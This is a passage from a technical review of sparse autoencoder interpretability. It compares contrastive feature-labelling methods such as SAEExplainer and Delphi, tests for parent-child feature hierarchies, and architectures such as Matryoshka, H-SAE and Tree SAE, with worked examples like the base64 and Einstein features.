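Meissen and colleagues made counterfactuals by using an image generator to produce pairs that should differ only in the target concept. This worked best for faces, where a concept such as glasses or a hat can be removed. It is much less clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. Even for faces, the best choice depended on the explainer. With Qwen3-VL, an open model, random images scored higher than counterfactuals (66.9 versus 64.7).

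Using similar real images as negatives gave worse results than using random ones on every dataset, and worse than using none at all with GPT-4.1. This may be partly because the test's non-activating images are not selected for similarity, so fine distinctions improve the score little. But on faces, precision fell from 66.3% without negatives to 64.7% with the better set of similar images. Making labels narrower should not by itself have lowered precision, so some labels were probably wrong. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images that differ only in the target concept are rare. If a supposed negative contains the concept too weakly to activate the feature, the explainer has to find some other difference.

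Neither study took its contrastive images from a neighbouring feature. Using a neighbour's images would ensure that the neighbour was active on each negative, but not that the two sets differed in only one respect. A sensible starting point would be to show the explainer random texts as well as neighbours' texts, and to keep the contrastive label only if it passes the retest.

### Contrastive prompts for language-model features

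Some language-model pipelines already use contrastive prompts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* prompts a model to find a property that the ten activating documents have and the ten non-activating ones lack. Delphi, the software library behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, has a "ContrastiveExplainer". It finds non-activating texts whose embeddings are close to those of the activating ones, according to EleutherAI's documentation, *Automated Interpretability*. The example settings allow 15 activating texts and five non-activating ones.

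These negatives are similar texts rather than texts from neighbouring features, so they could help rule out "houses" as the label for feature 9706 without showing that the feature ignores "have". The documentation includes no comparison with Delphi's default explainer, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

One study has tested a system that could look for contrasts itself. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for testing its own hypotheses about features of Gemma 2 2B. The agent could write pairs of sentences that differed only in the suspected trigger, and sentences that should not activate the feature. For one feature, sentences about music videos showed that the trigger was recorded evidence rather than the word "video".

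On 27 features, the agent's labels had a mean detection score of 80.9%, compared with 85.1% for Delphi's default labels. These scores came from ordinary detection, so they don't show whether the agent's labels were better at separating neighbours. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of contrast, because the agent had many other tools and often spent its time rewording labels to raise their scores. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or at least $39,000 for 100,000 features.

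### SAEExplainer's training from activations

To give SAEExplainer a feature's decoder direction, He and colleagues scale the direction to a suitable length and add it to the model's activations at a placeholder in the prompt. They first train the model to reproduce Neuronpedia's default labels, using 20,000 features for the Llama layer that contains the "has" and "have" features.

The next stage teaches the model to prefer labels that lead to strong activations. For each of another 10,000 features, the model writes six candidate labels. A second language model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of the four produces:

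$$s(e) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}_e} a(t)$$

Here $e$ is the label, $\mathcal{T}_e$ is its set of texts and $a(t)$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. The best candidate becomes the preferred label, $y_w$. The rejected label, $y_l$, is normally the best of those that score at least 15% lower. If the six scores are 9.0, 8.5, 7.4, 3.0, 0 and 0, the label scoring 9.0 is preferred and the one scoring 7.4 is rejected. A rejected label that still scores fairly well makes the comparison harder than one that fails completely. He and colleagues skip a feature if no candidate works well enough or if all six score about the same.

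Direct preference optimisation then trains the model on these pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a label, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability before this round, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred label becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises departures from the earlier model. He and colleagues then have the improved model write new candidates and repeat the process once.

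For example, one feature's label after the first stage was about naval ships and their specifications, and none of ten test texts activated the feature strongly. After one round of preference training, the label was about shipbuilding, naval history and the fates of ship classes, and eight of the ten texts did. After two rounds, it was about building and commissioning ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and all ten did.

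The table extends the earlier comparison to six layers, with 300 unseen features in each. It shows how often a text written from a feature's label strongly activated that feature. The third column is for labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote from activating texts.

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia default | Better of Claude and GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
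| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

SAEExplainer leads in every row, although this measure resembles its training reward. A test with people is more independent of that reward and closer to the problem of telling neighbouring features apart. Three annotators read each label and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. Over 50 features, they were right 87% of the time with SAEExplainer's labels, 81% with Claude's, 75% with GPT-5's and 62% with Neuronpedia's default labels. The lead over Claude is only three features, but the lead over the default labels is substantial.

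He and colleagues call their training contrastive because it compares better and worse labels for the same feature. The training never compares two features, and its reward puts little pressure on the model to separate them. Suppose the label for feature 9706 is "forms of 'have'", and half of the texts written from it contain "has". The chance that at least one of four texts activates the feature is $1-0.5^4 = 94\%$, so this label would usually score about as well as "the word 'has'". A reward based on the feature's average activation over the four texts, minus its neighbours' activations on them, would penalise the broader label. He and colleagues did not try this reward, but it would fit into their training with few other changes.

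### The costs of contrastive wording

Precise wording can lower a label's score even when the label is right. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to label the same 27 features with full access to Neuronpedia's tools. Their labels covered edge cases and stated boundaries, but had a mean detection score of only 58.0%. For one feature, the label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications led the scorer, which was also Claude Haiku 4.5, to make mistakes. A stronger model or a person might apply such labels more accurately.

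Negations may be especially hard to use in labels. EleutherAI noted in 2024 that language models were not good at writing negations consistently, or texts that almost contain a concept. Newer models are probably better at both, but it still seems safer to use a positive description when one exists. In the invented music example, "bowed string instruments" identifies feature B without adding "not plucked ones". Absorption is an exception because "starts with S, except 'short'" has no simple positive equivalent.

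Narrower labels can also miss some of a feature's uses, as labels written from only the strongest examples do. In SAEExplainer, He and colleagues found a related effect when they raised the number of candidate labels from two to ten. More of the generated texts activated the features, but the labels described the features' effects on the model's output less well. The researchers suggest that choosing the label with the highest activation narrows its meaning.

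Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on the test. Suppose a contrastive label accepts 10 percentage points fewer of the feature's own texts but rejects 60 points more of its neighbour's. Balanced accuracy rises by $(0.60-0.10)/2 = 0.25$ when the feature's texts are tested against the neighbour's. When they are tested against random texts, almost all of which were already rejected, it falls by 0.05, so someone who used only this test would reject the better label.

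A contrastive label also depends on which neighbours it is compared with. Each of the five coffee features that Ronge and colleagues found in one layer has four rivals, and wording that separates it from one may not separate it from the other three. In a wider dictionary, "the word 'has'" might fit two features, one for possession and one for uses like "has left", so the label would need new wording. It therefore makes sense to store the contrast separately from the main description, with the index numbers of the neighbours. "The word 'has'" could then stay as the main description, while a note that feature 18653 covers "have" and "had" would apply only to this dictionary.

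## How can one tell that one feature is the parent of another?

A parent feature should be active wherever its child is, and the child's meaning should fall within the parent's. Most methods check only the activations, using a test called activation coverage. This test accepts some unrelated pairs and rejects true pairs in which absorption stops the parent from activating when the child does. Several newer kinds of SAE build the hierarchy into the dictionary instead. Tree SAE, the most explicit of them, adds a test based on decoder directions.

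### Activation coverage and masked cosine similarity

Let $T_p$ be the set of tokens on which the candidate parent is active, and $T_c$ the set for the candidate child. The parent's coverage of the child is

$$\mathrm{cov}(p,c) = \frac{|T_p \cap T_c|}{|T_c|}.$$

A feature counts as the parent of another if its coverage of that feature, the share of the other feature's active tokens on which it is also active, exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose that in a sample of 10 million tokens, feature A from the invented music example is active on 10,000 tokens, feature B on 1,000, and both on 950. A's coverage of B is 0.95, while B's coverage of A is only 0.095, so A is the parent.

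Masked cosine similarity, which Bricken and colleagues introduced in 2023, also takes activation strength into account. If $p_t$ and $c_t$ are the two features' activations at token $t$, their similarity over a set of tokens $T$ is

$$m_T(p,c) = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} p_t\,c_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t \in T} p_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t \in T} c_t^2}}.$$

The original version computes this over each feature's active tokens in turn and keeps the higher value. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, made the measure directed by using only the child's tokens. They also multiplied it by the ratio of the features' maximum activations, hoping to play down features that are never strongly active, and linked a pair if

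$$m_{T_c}(p,c) \times \frac{\max_t c_t}{\max_t p_t} > 0.6.$$

If each feature has the same strength whenever it is active, $m_{T_c}$ equals the square root of coverage. Without the scaling, a cut-off of 0.6 then requires a coverage of only 0.36, which is loose for a rule that a child should not fire without its parent.

Adding activation strengths to the measure does not seem to help. *Tree SAE* compares four versions, with and without activation strengths and with and without scaling. By the paper's own test of valid pairs, the version with neither, which is close to plain coverage, did best, and the version with both did worst.

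### Unrelated features that pass

A feature that is active on 60% of tokens will cover about 60% of any unrelated feature's activations by chance. If activation strengths are constant, its masked cosine similarity will be about $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.77$, well above 0.6. A high threshold for coverage would exclude this feature. It would not exclude a feature that is active on most content words but inactive on punctuation and words like "the", because that feature would cover almost any feature for a topic.

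Comparing coverage with how often the candidate parent is active overall exposes both cases. The figures below are invented.

| Candidate parent of feature B | Share of all tokens | Coverage of B | Coverage divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments (A) | 0.1% | 95% | 950 |
| Unrelated, active at random | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Unrelated, active on most content words | 60% | 98% | 1.6 |

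*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) takes the simpler step of removing very densely connected features when building hierarchies for image models.

One dictionary in *Tree SAE* has a dense feature, feature 3098, that is active on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning. Its decoder direction is close to the first principal component, the direction along which the model's activations vary most. Most of its interpretable, less active child features have perfect coverage, whereas chance would give 20%. This may be partly because this kind of dictionary allows a feature to fire only when its assigned parent does.

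Coverage can also be misleading when the parent is less active. Feature 1343 in another of these dictionaries responds to words such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". Its children according to coverage include two sensible ones, one of which is for Monday, but also a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature is only weakly active on those words.

Masked cosine similarity would not reliably detect when a candidate parent is only weakly active on the child's tokens, because cosine ignores overall scale. If the candidate parent has a strength of 0.1 on every token where the child has a strength of 5, their cosine is 1. Requiring a minimum strength from the parent would remove such pairs, but it would also remove some true parent-child pairs.

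### True pairs that absorption hides

In the simple model that Chanin and colleagues analyse, a partly absorbed parent still fires weakly on its child's cases, so coverage stays at 1. Once absorption is complete, coverage drops to 0 and would not identify the "starts with S" feature as the parent of the "short" feature.

Requiring a minimum activation strength makes the test fail more easily. In one of the simulations described earlier, partly absorbed parents kept only about a fifth of their usual activation, so a minimum of 25% would exclude them.

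Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show how often a parent feature can be inactive on inputs it should cover. They trained dictionaries on gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns whole texts into vectors, and looked for features that track first letters. The table shows how often the feature for "a" was active on inputs starting with each of four longer prefixes.

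| Width of dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | "ah" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% | 100% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

In this analysis, the dictionary of 2,048 features has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" but none for "ah". The parent's activation has gaps only where one of these three narrower features applies, so a search with a coverage threshold of 0.9 would miss all three true parent-child pairs. In the widest dictionary, the parent is active almost everywhere it should be, even though all four narrower features are present.

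Decoder directions can help find the missing pairs. Under full absorption, the child's direction is $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, which has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with the parent's. For pairs with perfect coverage, *Tree SAE* reports a cosine of only about 0.06 in an ordinary dictionary. Coverage and decoder cosine therefore tend to find different pairs. A careful search needs both, and could still miss "short", whose direction is not close to its parent's.

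A narrower dictionary can also show what the parent looked like before absorption. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths on a small language model trained on children's stories. At a width of 300, one feature responds to female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". At 1,000, its counterpart no longer responds to "Lily" or "Sue", which have their own features. Comparing the two dictionaries suggests that the name features belong under the general one, even though they don't fire together with it in the wider dictionary.

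### Why a child can have several parents

The coverage test allows a child to have more than one parent. A feature for jazz violinists could fall under both jazz and string instruments. When Bussmann and colleagues traced features across dictionaries of increasing width, some features passed the similarity threshold with several parents. The features therefore formed a directed acyclic graph, which has arrows from parents to children and no loops, rather than a tree. They drew the graph as a tree by keeping only each child's most similar parent, which makes the diagram easier to read but discards true relations.

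Multiple parents are common in the image dictionaries that Grandien and colleagues studied. They linked features by conditional activation, which is essentially coverage, and removed any direct link that a longer path already implied. For example, if "music" links to "jazz" and "jazz" links to "John Coltrane", they would remove a direct link from "music" to "John Coltrane". After this removal, an ordinary TopK dictionary still had about 3,011 links among 2,120 features. A tree of that size would have at most 2,119 links, so the features with parents must average at least 1.4 parents each.

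A parent feature in such a graph is not always a broader category that includes its children. In one dictionary's graph, "pool" was the parent of swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The images have little in common, but CLIP, the underlying model, learned from images paired with text and places things with the same word close together. Another graph put angels under birds, probably because of their wings. These links may accurately reflect how CLIP represents images, but labeling an angel "a kind of bird" would misstate the relation.

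Grandien and colleagues therefore test more than coverage. They ask whether:

- the parent is more general than the child, judged by how varied its activating images are
- siblings resemble one another
- an active parent usually has at least one active child
- the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child.

The ordinary dictionary did well on generality and sibling similarity, but its parent features seldom had an active child, and the strengths of parents and children matched poorly. Grandien and colleagues call this mismatch soft absorption. It can also occur without a fault in the dictionary, since a model may assign a higher probability to an image showing an egg than to the egg having come from a chicken.

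### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE discourages absorption by making the early features in the dictionary useful without the later ones. Bussmann and colleagues choose a series of increasing sizes $\mathcal{M}$ and require the first $m$ features to reconstruct the input for every $m$ in the series:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert^2$$

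The full loss also has a term that helps revive dead features. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features contribute to all five reconstructions, which favours broad concepts, while the last 34,816 contribute only to the full reconstruction and can be more specific.

The earlier example of a parent direction $\mathbf{p}$ and a child direction $\mathbf{c}$ shows why this works. Suppose the smallest group contains only the parent feature, and the child concept occurs in 10% of the parent's cases. If the parent feature stays active on the child's cases, the small group misses only $\mathbf{c}$, an error of 1. If absorption turns the parent feature off in those cases, the group misses $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, an error of 2. Averaged over the parent's cases, absorption raises the error from 0.1 to 0.2. The full dictionary can reconstruct the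 input perfectly either way, so an ordinary SAE would not incur this extra error.

This argument does not always hold. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a formal version and notes that it must also assume that the smallest group's feature lines up with the parent. Under that assumption, a child feature fires only if $\lambda$, the penalty for each additional active feature, is less than $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the part that distinguishes the child. The dictionary can therefore lose weak distinctions even when it keeps the parent.

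Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary, compared with 0.49 for Batch TopK, with an average of 40 active features per token. The Matryoshka dictionary needed about one feature per first letter rather than about three, but it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Jin and colleagues found a smaller gain from a much lower baseline, so the size of the benefit depends on the dictionaries compared.

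Using three groups instead of five moved the results closer to those of an ordinary SAE. Using ten reduced absorption slightly further but made reconstruction and label scores much worse.

A Matryoshka SAE orders its features but does not link parents to children. A feature among the first 2,048 is probably broad, but researchers still have to find its children, usually by coverage. On CLIP images, Grandien and colleagues found that parents in such a dictionary were not clearly more general than their children. A variant that nests the number of active features, rather than the dictionary size, did better. It had about 1,147 features at the third level or deeper, compared with two for the version with nested sizes. It is unclear whether the same would hold for text.

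### A small dictionary for each parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, give every broad feature a small SAE of its own. Their design, H-SAE, follows earlier evidence that language models represent a specific concept as a general direction plus a refinement, so that "corgi" is "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. The reconstruction is

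$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } K} \Big( z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{U}_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(\mathbf{P}_j\,\mathbf{x}) \Big).$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of parent $j$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its direction. The matrix $\mathbf{P}_j$ maps the input into a space of four or eight dimensions reserved for that parent's children, and $\mathbf{U}_j$ maps the result back. Each small SAE has 16 or 64 child features and keeps only the most active one. To limit computation, it runs only when its parent is among the $K$ active features. The loss also includes a tenth of the reconstruction error from the parents alone. This term trains the parents to represent concepts instead of only selecting a group of children.

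In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, this produced a parent feature for marriage, whose children were for divorce, engagement and marriage itself, and a parent feature for airports, with one child for US airports and another for airport size. H-SAE reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE and had less absorption. It also had less duplication between languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active features at the last token. On average, 8.4 out of a possible 16 features differed between English and French, versus 9.8 for the standard SAE.

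In an H-SAE, children cannot fire without their parent, so coverage is no evidence of a true relation. Grandien and colleagues trained an H-SAE on images and concluded that its hierarchy lacked semantic meaning, because many children were more abstract than their parents or had no clear interpretation. But their H-SAE had only 361 parents, while Muchane and colleagues trained dictionaries with thousands, so the result may not carry over to language models.

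Giving every parent the same number of children also suits concepts poorly. A feature for question words may need only a few children, while one for cities could use hundreds. Letting only one child be active at a time assumes that a parent's subtypes exclude one another. *Digging Deeper* (2026) uses a similar architecture but allows several children of the same parent to be active together.

### Tree SAE

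Tree SAE combines explicit links with nested reconstruction. Its features form layers, and each feature has one parent in an earlier layer or a notional root that is always active. A child's activation counts only if its parent is active:

$$f_c^*(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} f_c(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if } f_p^*(\mathbf{x}) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This guarantees coverage, so *Tree SAE* adds a reconstruction condition. For each child, the researchers train a linear probe to separate the tokens that activate the child from all other tokens. They treat the probe's direction, $\mathbf{d}_c^*$, as the true direction of the child's concept. The score is the smaller of its similarities to the two decoder directions:

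$$S(p,c) = \min\big(\mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_c,\; \mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_p\big)$$

A high score means that both features help build the child's concept. The time feature scores high with its two real children and low with the feature for political parties. The dense feature 3098 also scores low with the children that coverage assigns to it.

Direction alone is not enough to identify a parent either. The Monday feature's decoder direction matches the Monday probe best, followed by that of a feature for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", and then that of the time feature. Coverage is needed to rule out the prefix feature, which shares some tokens with the Monday feature but does not cover Monday as a concept.

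The training loss encourages parents to meet the reconstruction condition because, as in a Matryoshka SAE, the features up to each layer must reconstruct the input on their own. We can simplify the paper's argument by considering only inputs that contain the child's concept. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the cosines of the parent's and child's decoder directions with the true direction, and suppose the two decoder directions are perpendicular. With the best activations, the parent alone leaves an error of $1-S_p^2$, and the pair together leaves $1-S_p^2-S_c^2$. An ordinary SAE minimises only the pair's error, while Tree SAE minimises the sum of the two errors.

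| Relation | $S_p$ | $S_c$ | Ordinary loss | Tree SAE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent is unrelated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child share the concept | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The parent has become the child | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss does not distinguish the three cases. Tree SAE's loss penalises the unrelated parent but, as the paper acknowledges, it is lowest when the parent learns the child's concept directly. In practice, the need to serve several children at once presumably prevents the parent from doing this.

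### Assigning children during training

In a fixed tree, some children would have parents that rarely fire, so those children could not learn. *Tree SAE* therefore moves dead features between parents during training. For each parent, it adds up the training loss on inputs where that parent is active and calls the total the parent's capacity, $C_p$. If the parent has $k_p$ children, each child's share is $C_p/k_p$. The algorithm makes the smallest share as large as possible by repeatedly giving the next child to the parent with the highest $C_p/(k_p+1)$. For example, if three parents have capacities of 12, 6 and 3, they get four, two and one of seven children, and each child's share is 3.

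Reallocation starts at intervals of 3,000 training steps and moves only features that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. Parents must be active at least once in 50,000 tokens. In a test on a four-layer dictionary, almost no features were dead after 40,000 steps with reallocation, while 8% of those in one layer remained dead without it. The paper nevertheless lists a high number of dead features as a limitation.

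The assignment depends on how much error a parent leaves, not on its meaning, so any relation in meaning has to develop afterwards, as the child learns to correct its parent's errors. A live child keeps its parent even if that parent is unsuitable, which may explain why some of the tree's links still violate the reconstruction condition.

### How well the tree does

The main experiments use layer 5 of GPT-2 small and dictionaries of 24,576 features. To compare hierarchies, the researchers sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each dictionary. They counted a pair as valid if both decoder directions were among the five that best matched the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more valid pairs than Matryoshka, matching pursuit or ordinary TopK dictionaries. This remained true when the researchers chose pairs by masked cosine similarity instead of the tree's own links, though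 the links did slightly better. The result is encouraging but not independent evidence, because the training loss pushes parents towards passing this test. No human raters checked whether the pairs made sense.

Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and better than ordinary dictionaries. They reconstructed activations better than both, and their label scores matched those of Matryoshka SAEs. Their features shared slightly more information with one another than Matryoshka features did. Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption at a width of about 6,000, but the two were roughly equal at about 49,000, so it is uncertain whether the benefit would last in the much wider dictionaries now in use.

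Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time, which the paper takes as evidence that they represent different aspects of their parent. Sparsity accounts for some of this low rate. In the sparsest two-layer version, the second layer has three features for every one in the first, and about 26 first-layer and six second-layer features are active per token. If each parent had three children, the 26 active parents would have 78 children that could be active, but only six would be, so even siblings with related meanings would often both be inactive. Two siblings can also split a concept at an arbitrary boundary and never be active together, so a low rate doesn't show that anyone could describe the difference between them.

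### What each method assumes about concepts

The matching pursuit SAE of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) is designed to find hierarchy by choosing features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. *SAE++* (2026), designed for models that handle both images and text, instead trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Each feature in the second SAE becomes a parent of the first-level features whose directions activate it.

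| Method | Source of the links | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | Joint activation | A child concept does not occur without its parent |
| Matryoshka SAE | None built in | Broad concepts are the most useful for a rough reconstruction |
| H-SAE | Fixed places under each parent | Each parent has a set number of subtypes, one at a time |
| Tree SAE | Assignment during training | Each child has one parent and shares part of its direction |
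| Matching pursuit SAE | None built in | A child adds a direction perpendicular to its parent's |
| SAE++ | Similar decoder directions | Related concepts point in similar directions |

These assumptions can conflict. SAE++ does not require parent and child to fire together, so it could find relations that coverage misses because of absorption. But it could miss a parent and child with perpendicular directions, the arrangement matching pursuit assumes. In the tests in *Tree SAE*, the matching pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than an ordinary dictionary. Using conditional activation on CLIP images, Grandien and colleagues found no hierarchy in the matching pursuit SAE, because its training discourages similar features from firing together.

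*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) provides independent evidence that language models represent hierarchies in a simple form. Linear methods can recover parent-child relations in four models and five domains, and changing the relevant directions steers the models' predictions. The information occupies about 150 to 250 dimensions and is largely specific to each domain. These results support the use of directions, but they don't show that each concept has a single parent or a fixed number of children.

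Peng and colleagues argue that built-in hierarchy may be less necessary than it seems. Their theory predicts that a dictionary learns the most common concepts first, and that a wide enough one with suitable sparsity will contain both parents and children. The return of the "a" feature in their widest dictionary fits this prediction. They also used activations to find 114,762 parent-child pairs in that dictionary, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

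But the widest dictionaries also had more active features per text (128) than the narrowest (32). When Peng and colleagues allowed narrower dictionaries as many active features as the widest, the "a" feature no longer disappeared at intermediate widths, so tight sparsity was probably the main cause of the disappearance. They tested only models that represent whole texts, however. In token-level dictionaries, as noted earlier, relaxing sparsity too far mixes unrelated concepts in one feature.

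## How are parents and children described together?

Once researchers have linked a parent feature to its children, they can use the link to label both. A child's label can name the parent's concept and say how the child differs. A parent's label can list the cases that its children cover instead. If a feature combines several broader concepts, its label can list them. Real features provide examples of all three, but no study appears to have tested whether such labels score better than labels written for each feature alone.

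### What distinguishes three base64 features

Base64 text consists of letters, digits and two symbols. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 512 features in which one feature seems to activate on every token of base64 text. Their dictionary of 4,096 features has three that together cover the same tokens. The labels below are based on their findings and give the parent's concept first, then the difference.

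| Feature | Width of dictionary | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 512 | Base64 text |
| 2357 | 4,096 | Base64 text: mainly letters |
| 2364 | 4,096 | Base64 text: mainly digits |
| 1544 | 4,096 | Base64 text: strings that encode readable text |

Bricken and colleagues first noticed that feature 2357 did not fire on all base64 strings. Its examples were mostly letters, while those of feature 2364 were mostly digits. Both features make largely the same next tokens more likely, but the digit feature gives much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this difference to how the model divides text into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so a token made of digits is probably followed by a non-digit.

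Feature 1544 had no obvious rule, but it responded to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. This led the researchers to decode the strongest examples for all three features, looking for the stretch of each string that gave the most printable characters. Only feature 1544's examples contained readable text.

Knowing the parent made this search much easier because it narrowed the question to which base64 strings activate feature 1544. Someone who saw that feature alone would have to explain a collection of random-looking strings.

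The three differences do not divide base64 text into separate categories, however, because a letter in a string that encodes readable text fits the labels of both 2357 and 1544. The strongest examples suggest that 1544 activates on such strings and 2357 does not, so the label of 2357 might need to be "letters in base64 text that does not encode readable text". Confirming this would require checking weaker examples.

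A description of the parent's concept can also be too broad. Bricken and colleagues compared feature 2357 with a simple statistical rule for strings of base64 characters and found a correlation of only 0.38. They think the correlation was low mostly because the rule was too broad and also accepted hexadecimal, another way of writing data, which has its own feature. A child whose label began with "random-looking letters and digits" would have the same problem.

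### When a parent needs exceptions

When absorption occurs, an accurate label for a parent feature can be longer than the label for its child. For the S feature that Chanin and colleagues found, "starts with S, except 'short'" predicts its activations better than "starts with S".

The cost of leaving out the exception is easy to calculate. If a parent skips a fraction $a$ of the tokens that fit its concept, and fires on all the others and nowhere else, the plain label has

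$$\text{recall} = 1, \qquad \text{precision} = 1-a.$$

With the absorption rates of 0.19 and 0.49 that different teams measured for ordinary dictionaries, precision would be about 0.81 and 0.51. (These rates are averages over letters and leave out some kinds of absorption.)

The problem would barely lower an ordinary detection score, because random tokens include few skipped S words. If the non-activating tokens were all skipped S words, the same label would score 0.5.

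An exception can name the skipped concept or point to the feature that covers it. "Except where feature 1085 is active" is exact if absorption is complete, but a scorer who sees only text can't apply it. That scorer can apply "except 'short'", but a list of such exceptions can become very long. In a wide dictionary, for example, the feature for female words described earlier could have a separate child for every common name.

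One solution is to name only the exceptions that account for many skipped tokens. In the dictionary that Zhang and colleagues examined, an exception for "st" would cover at most 45% of the S feature's misses. It would also be wrong for any "st" words the parent still fires on, so the explainer should test the exception both on those words and on the ones the parent skips. Where absorption is partial, "weaker on 'short'" would be more accurate than "except 'short'".

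### Labels made of components

A feature for Einstein has no single natural parent. Leask and colleagues broke it into parts with a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE. It approximates each decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the first SAE as

$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j g_j(\mathbf{d}_i)\,\mathbf{m}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{m}_j$ is the direction of component $j$, $g_j$ is its strength, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. Only a few components are active for each feature.

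The team trained the meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. This is a very small dataset by the usual standards, so they went through it 2,000 times. The meta-SAE has 2,304 components, with an average of four active per feature.

To label a component, GPT-4o-mini read the isolated labels and strongest examples of the features that used it, then described what they had in common. Some of the results are intuitive and others less so:

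| Feature | Labels of its components |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science and scientists; famous people; space and astronomy; Germany; electricity; words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities; words starting with R; Ireland; sports leagues; activities and actions |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

A direction can encode spelling as well as meaning, as the label "Words starting with a capital E" shows. The label "Californian cities" may reflect where many technology companies are based, but it would mislead someone trying to predict which texts activate the Android feature. Component labels describe what a feature adds to the model's activations, and a text need not fit all of them to activate the feature.

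To test the descriptions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the component labels for one feature and asked it to choose that feature's isolated label from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected by chance. The four wrong options came from random features, so the component label "scientist" alone might be enough to pick out "Einstein". A more relevant test would include other German scientists among the wrong options.

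The components may not separate such features. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what distinguishes two close neighbours could be in the remaining 45%. There are over a trillion ways to choose four of the 2,304 components, enough in principle to give every feature a different set, but Leask and colleagues did not report how many features share the same components. For now, components look more useful as an addition to a label than as a replacement for one.

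### Reading labelled trees critically

*Tree SAE* presents four labelled trees as evidence that its features break general concepts into specific ones. The root of one tree is feature 3410, "Adjective that is followed by a noun", and its children include features for "subsequent", "various" and "wanted".

The root feature can't detect that a noun follows, though it may help predict one. The dictionary is for GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, so at the word "various" the model has no access to the next word. "Adjectives that usually come before a noun" would be a safer label for the root.

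The word "wanted" can be an adjective, as in "a wanted man", or a verb, as in "she wanted a car". In this design, a child can fire only when its parent does, so if the child fires on the verb, the parent's label is wrong. If the child fires only on the adjective, its label is incomplete and should be "'wanted' as an adjective".

Another tree starts from feature 135, "Entity and Corporation names and context". Its branches separate company names from the general feature, which seems sensible. But because the root's label includes "and context", almost any business text would fit it, and it is hard to find a child that would contradict it.

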